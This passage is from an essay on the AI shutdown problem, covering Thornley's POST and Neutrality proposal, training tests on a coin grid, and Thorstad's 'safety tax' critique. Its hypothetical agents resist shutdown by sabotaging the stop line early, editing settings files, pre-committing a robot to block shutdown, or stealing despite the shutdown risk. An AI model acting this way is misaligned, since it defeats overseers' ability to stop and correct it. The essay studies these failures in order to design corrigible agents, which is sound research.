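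That reply deals well with the consequences of stopping, but not with uncertainty about whether the agent will stop. Suppose that under one plan the agent produces an excellent schedule, with one chance in a billion of missing a stop command. Under another, it spends the night checking the line to the overseer, which halves that chance. An agent that first compares how likely it is to obey under each plan will choose the second and produce no schedule. This can't happen in the formal model, because the robot directly chooses whether to shut down. A designer could likewise apply the priority on obedience only to deliberate choices to disobey.

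The model also leaves out time, as Benavoli and colleagues say, so early sabotage is again a problem in the delivery example. An agent that blocks the line before any command exists never disobeys an instruction, so its first score is as good as that of an agent that obeyed a command. The choice then depends on the second score, which is higher if the agent finishes the schedule. As with the finite penalty, the first score therefore has to cover tampering that happens before a command, and the designer has to specify what counts as tampering.

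Such a ranking is also hard to learn from examples. If the training examples don't record whether the human wanted a shutdown, the agent will learn to prefer whichever was more common, shutting down or staying on. Benavoli and colleagues therefore suggest building in the ranking and learning only the task values, but they leave open how to implement it.

### Having no preference about the length of the run

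Thornley proposes training agents to satisfy a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). Such an agent has preferences between many pairs of runs of the same length, but none between runs of different lengths. Thornley says an agent lacks a preference between two runs if it would choose between them at random.

He compares this with choosing ice cream. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always choose mint with chips over plain mint. The chips improve the mint without making it preferable to pistachio. For a POST-agent, no improvement, however large, creates a preference between runs of different lengths, so the agent has no preference between a one-hour run that ends with a schedule worth 0.63 and a ten-hour run that ends with one worth almost 1.

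This seems to imply that the agent will choose at random between resisting and complying. Thornley replies that a competent agent never faces a choice between two runs of definite length. Whatever it does, the agent gives every length some probability, by the same reasoning as Cromwell's rule. Resisting only shifts probability from short runs to long ones.

He then argues that a competent agent won't give anything up to shift probability between things it has no preference between. If an ice cream shop picks your flavour by spinning a wheel, and you have no preference between the flavours, you wouldn't pay the server a dollar to bias the wheel. Similarly, a POST-agent won't give anything up to make a longer run more likely. Thornley calls this Neutrality. If one option is at least as good as another for every possible length of run, and better for at least one, the agent chooses it.

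Suppose a stop command arrives after one hour. If the agent complies, there is still a 1% chance that the shutdown fails and the agent works for the full ten hours. Resisting raises this chance to 50% but carries a direct penalty of 0.001.

| | Value if the run ends at 1 hour | Value if the run lasts 10 hours | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 0.632 | 1.000 | 0.636 |
| Resist | 0.631 | 0.999 | 0.815 |

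A maximizer resists because resisting has a higher expected value than complying (0.815 against 0.636). A POST-agent compares the options one column at a time, and complying is better in the first two columns. The term s × R(t) measures the advantage of a long run over a short one, so it drops out of the POST-agent's resistance condition. Any expected loss from resisting is then enough to make the agent comply, however much work is left. A risk that the overseer will discard the schedule also counts against resisting, because it lowers the expected value of runs that end early.

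### How such an agent can still plan

Neutrality alone doesn't determine which plan an agent chooses when one is better for short runs and the other for long ones. For these cases, Thornley adds conditions including Transitivity and derives a stronger rule, Neutrality+. Roughly, the agent calculates a plan's expected utility for each possible run length, adds up the results and ignores how the plan changes the probabilities of those lengths. It behaves like a maximizer that is certain it can't affect when it is shut down, even though it may know that it can.

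In one example, an agent can earn its user one dollar now, or three dollars at the next step if it is still running. The agent invests and waits for the three dollars. A designer can set the relative weight of each run length during training, so the agent can give little weight to unlikely lengths.

This agent also has a reason to keep a partial product, unlike the agent that is compensated for stopping. Suppose it gives equal weight to runs of three and five hours. The ordinary planner scores 0.950 + 0.993 = 1.943. The procedure that produces nothing until the end scores 0 + 0.999 = 0.999, so the agent keeps the ordinary planner.

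### When resisting costs nothing

If c is zero, resisting gives the agent the same value as complying for every length of run. Changing the probabilities of the lengths doesn't make either option preferable, so on Thornley's account of choice, the agent picks at random and sometimes resists. If resisting has a slight benefit, the agent may resist every time. The sign of c therefore matters as much as it did with utility indifference.

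Thornley argues that c is almost always positive, because resisting takes resources away from the agent's task. Positive marginal value usually gives an agent a reason to resist shutdown, but here it gives the delivery agent a reason not to. Another minute of planning still adds something, and the agent would lose that gain if it spent the minute editing the settings file, so it leaves the file alone.

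Diminishing returns make that loss tiny. An agent that loses a minute of a ten-hour run loses the last minute of planning, which is worth less than 0.000001. In theory this is enough, but a trained agent may not detect such a small difference. If the work can reach a point where more time adds nothing, there may be no loss at all.

To deter resistance, Thornley suggests making it use up resources, or promising to stop trading with agents that resist. A learned aversion to resisting would also help, even if it were weak and covered only some cases. In the previous section, an aversion of 0.05 didn't stop the delivery agent from resisting early in the night. For a POST-agent, an aversion of 0.001 is enough in any case the aversion covers.

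An agent may also block a shutdown by accident. Thornley imagines one that builds a paperclip factory on the most convenient site, which happens to be on top of its only shutdown button. The agent doesn't move the factory because any other site would be less convenient. He proposes having several independent ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by chance.

But those ways have to count as shutdown for the agent. Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal, so a POST-agent robot will still take care not to get hit by a car. By the same definition, an overseer who pulls the plug without sending the signal has not shut the agent down. The agent treats this as an accident, like being hit by a car, and may be willing to give something up to prevent it.

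### When a small cost isn't enough

Thornley discusses an agent that arranges its resistance to shutdown before it knows which of two situations it will face. The agent is sure to earn two dollars. There is a 50% chance that it will run for one more step and earn nothing more. Otherwise, it will probably be shut down before that step, but would earn three more dollars if it weren't. The agent can build a robot that blocks the shutdown only in the second situation.

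The robot doesn't increase what the agent earns in either case, but it changes how common each kind of long run is. Average earnings rise from $2.50 to $3.33 in long runs and stay at $2 in short runs. Because the agent judges each length separately, the robot looks like an improvement.

In Thornley's version with a cost, the robot costs a dollar and the agent doesn't build it. But if the agent weights the two lengths equally, it would pay up to about 42 cents, so a very small cost no longer deters it. He replies that the agent can pay to resist only if it can commit itself or another machine in advance, because once it has the news, it will no longer be willing to pay. It will also choose the cheapest method, which probably won't include hiding its actions, so people can notice and shut it down.

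A POST-agent can also be reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn one dollar honestly or steal two. Stealing makes it 99% likely that someone will shut it down before it can earn another hundred dollars. The agent steals, because two dollars is better than one whether the run is short or long. The delivery agent might similarly break a rule for a tiny improvement in the schedule, even if doing so made shutdown almost certain. Thornley considers this tolerable because people can then shut the agent down and retrain it to care about the rule.

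### Training and its price

Thornley's training method for POST gives an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length and prevents it from remembering which lengths it chose before. The agent's best strategy is therefore to choose the length at random.

Thorstad describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) tested this method. An agent moves around a small grid collecting coins, and it can delay its shutdown by moving onto a square that presses a button. The tests measured neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is highest when the agent makes all the available run lengths equally likely. With two lengths, it is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness compares the coins the agent collects with the most it could have collected in a run of that length. Agents trained with the new reward scored close to the maximum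 on both measures.

These agents chose between runs of definite length, so the tests show that training can produce the random choice Thornley needs. They are weaker evidence for his further claim that a capable agent in an uncertain setting will consistently refuse to give up anything for a longer run.

Thorstad objects that the usefulness score ignores how many more coins an agent could collect in a longer run. In one grid, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button, which adds three more. An ordinary agent often learns to press it and collect both coins. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, yet gets the maximum usefulness score, because the score compares its short runs only with other short runs. Even if the longer run offered a thousand coins, the neutral agent would still press the button only half the time. Thorstad says that Cullen and colleagues recognize that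 the expected number of coins is closer to what people ordinarily mean by usefulness.

He compares the agent to someone who doesn't pay his taxes because he will be better off with the money whether or not he goes to jail. This reasoning ignores that paying would make jail less likely. Thornley's answer to this kind of comparison is that the reasoning fails for the taxpayer because he prefers to stay out of jail, whereas a POST-agent has no preference for a longer run. This answer defends the agent's consistency, but it doesn't help a user who would have preferred the longer run and the extra coins.

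For the delivery firm, the residual gain limits this loss. Suppose the overseer plans to stop the agent after one hour, but would allow two more if the agent spent a minute explaining what they would add. The schedule would improve from 0.63 to 0.95. A POST-agent that cares only about the schedule won't explain, because doing so would take a minute from its planning whatever the length of the run. If the overseer plans to stop it after five hours, two more hours would add only 0.006, so the firm loses almost nothing. With the logarithmic profile, the loss could be large even after 99 hours.

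The firm can recover some of the loss by changing what the agent values within runs of the same length. POST permits almost any preference of this kind, including one for telling the overseer accurately what more time would achieve. An agent with that preference would send the message because of it, and the overseer would decide whether to let the agent continue. This wouldn't help when the overseer is absent or has to decide too quickly to read a message. Thorstad regards the lost performance as a "safety tax" and argues that whether it is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without such training.
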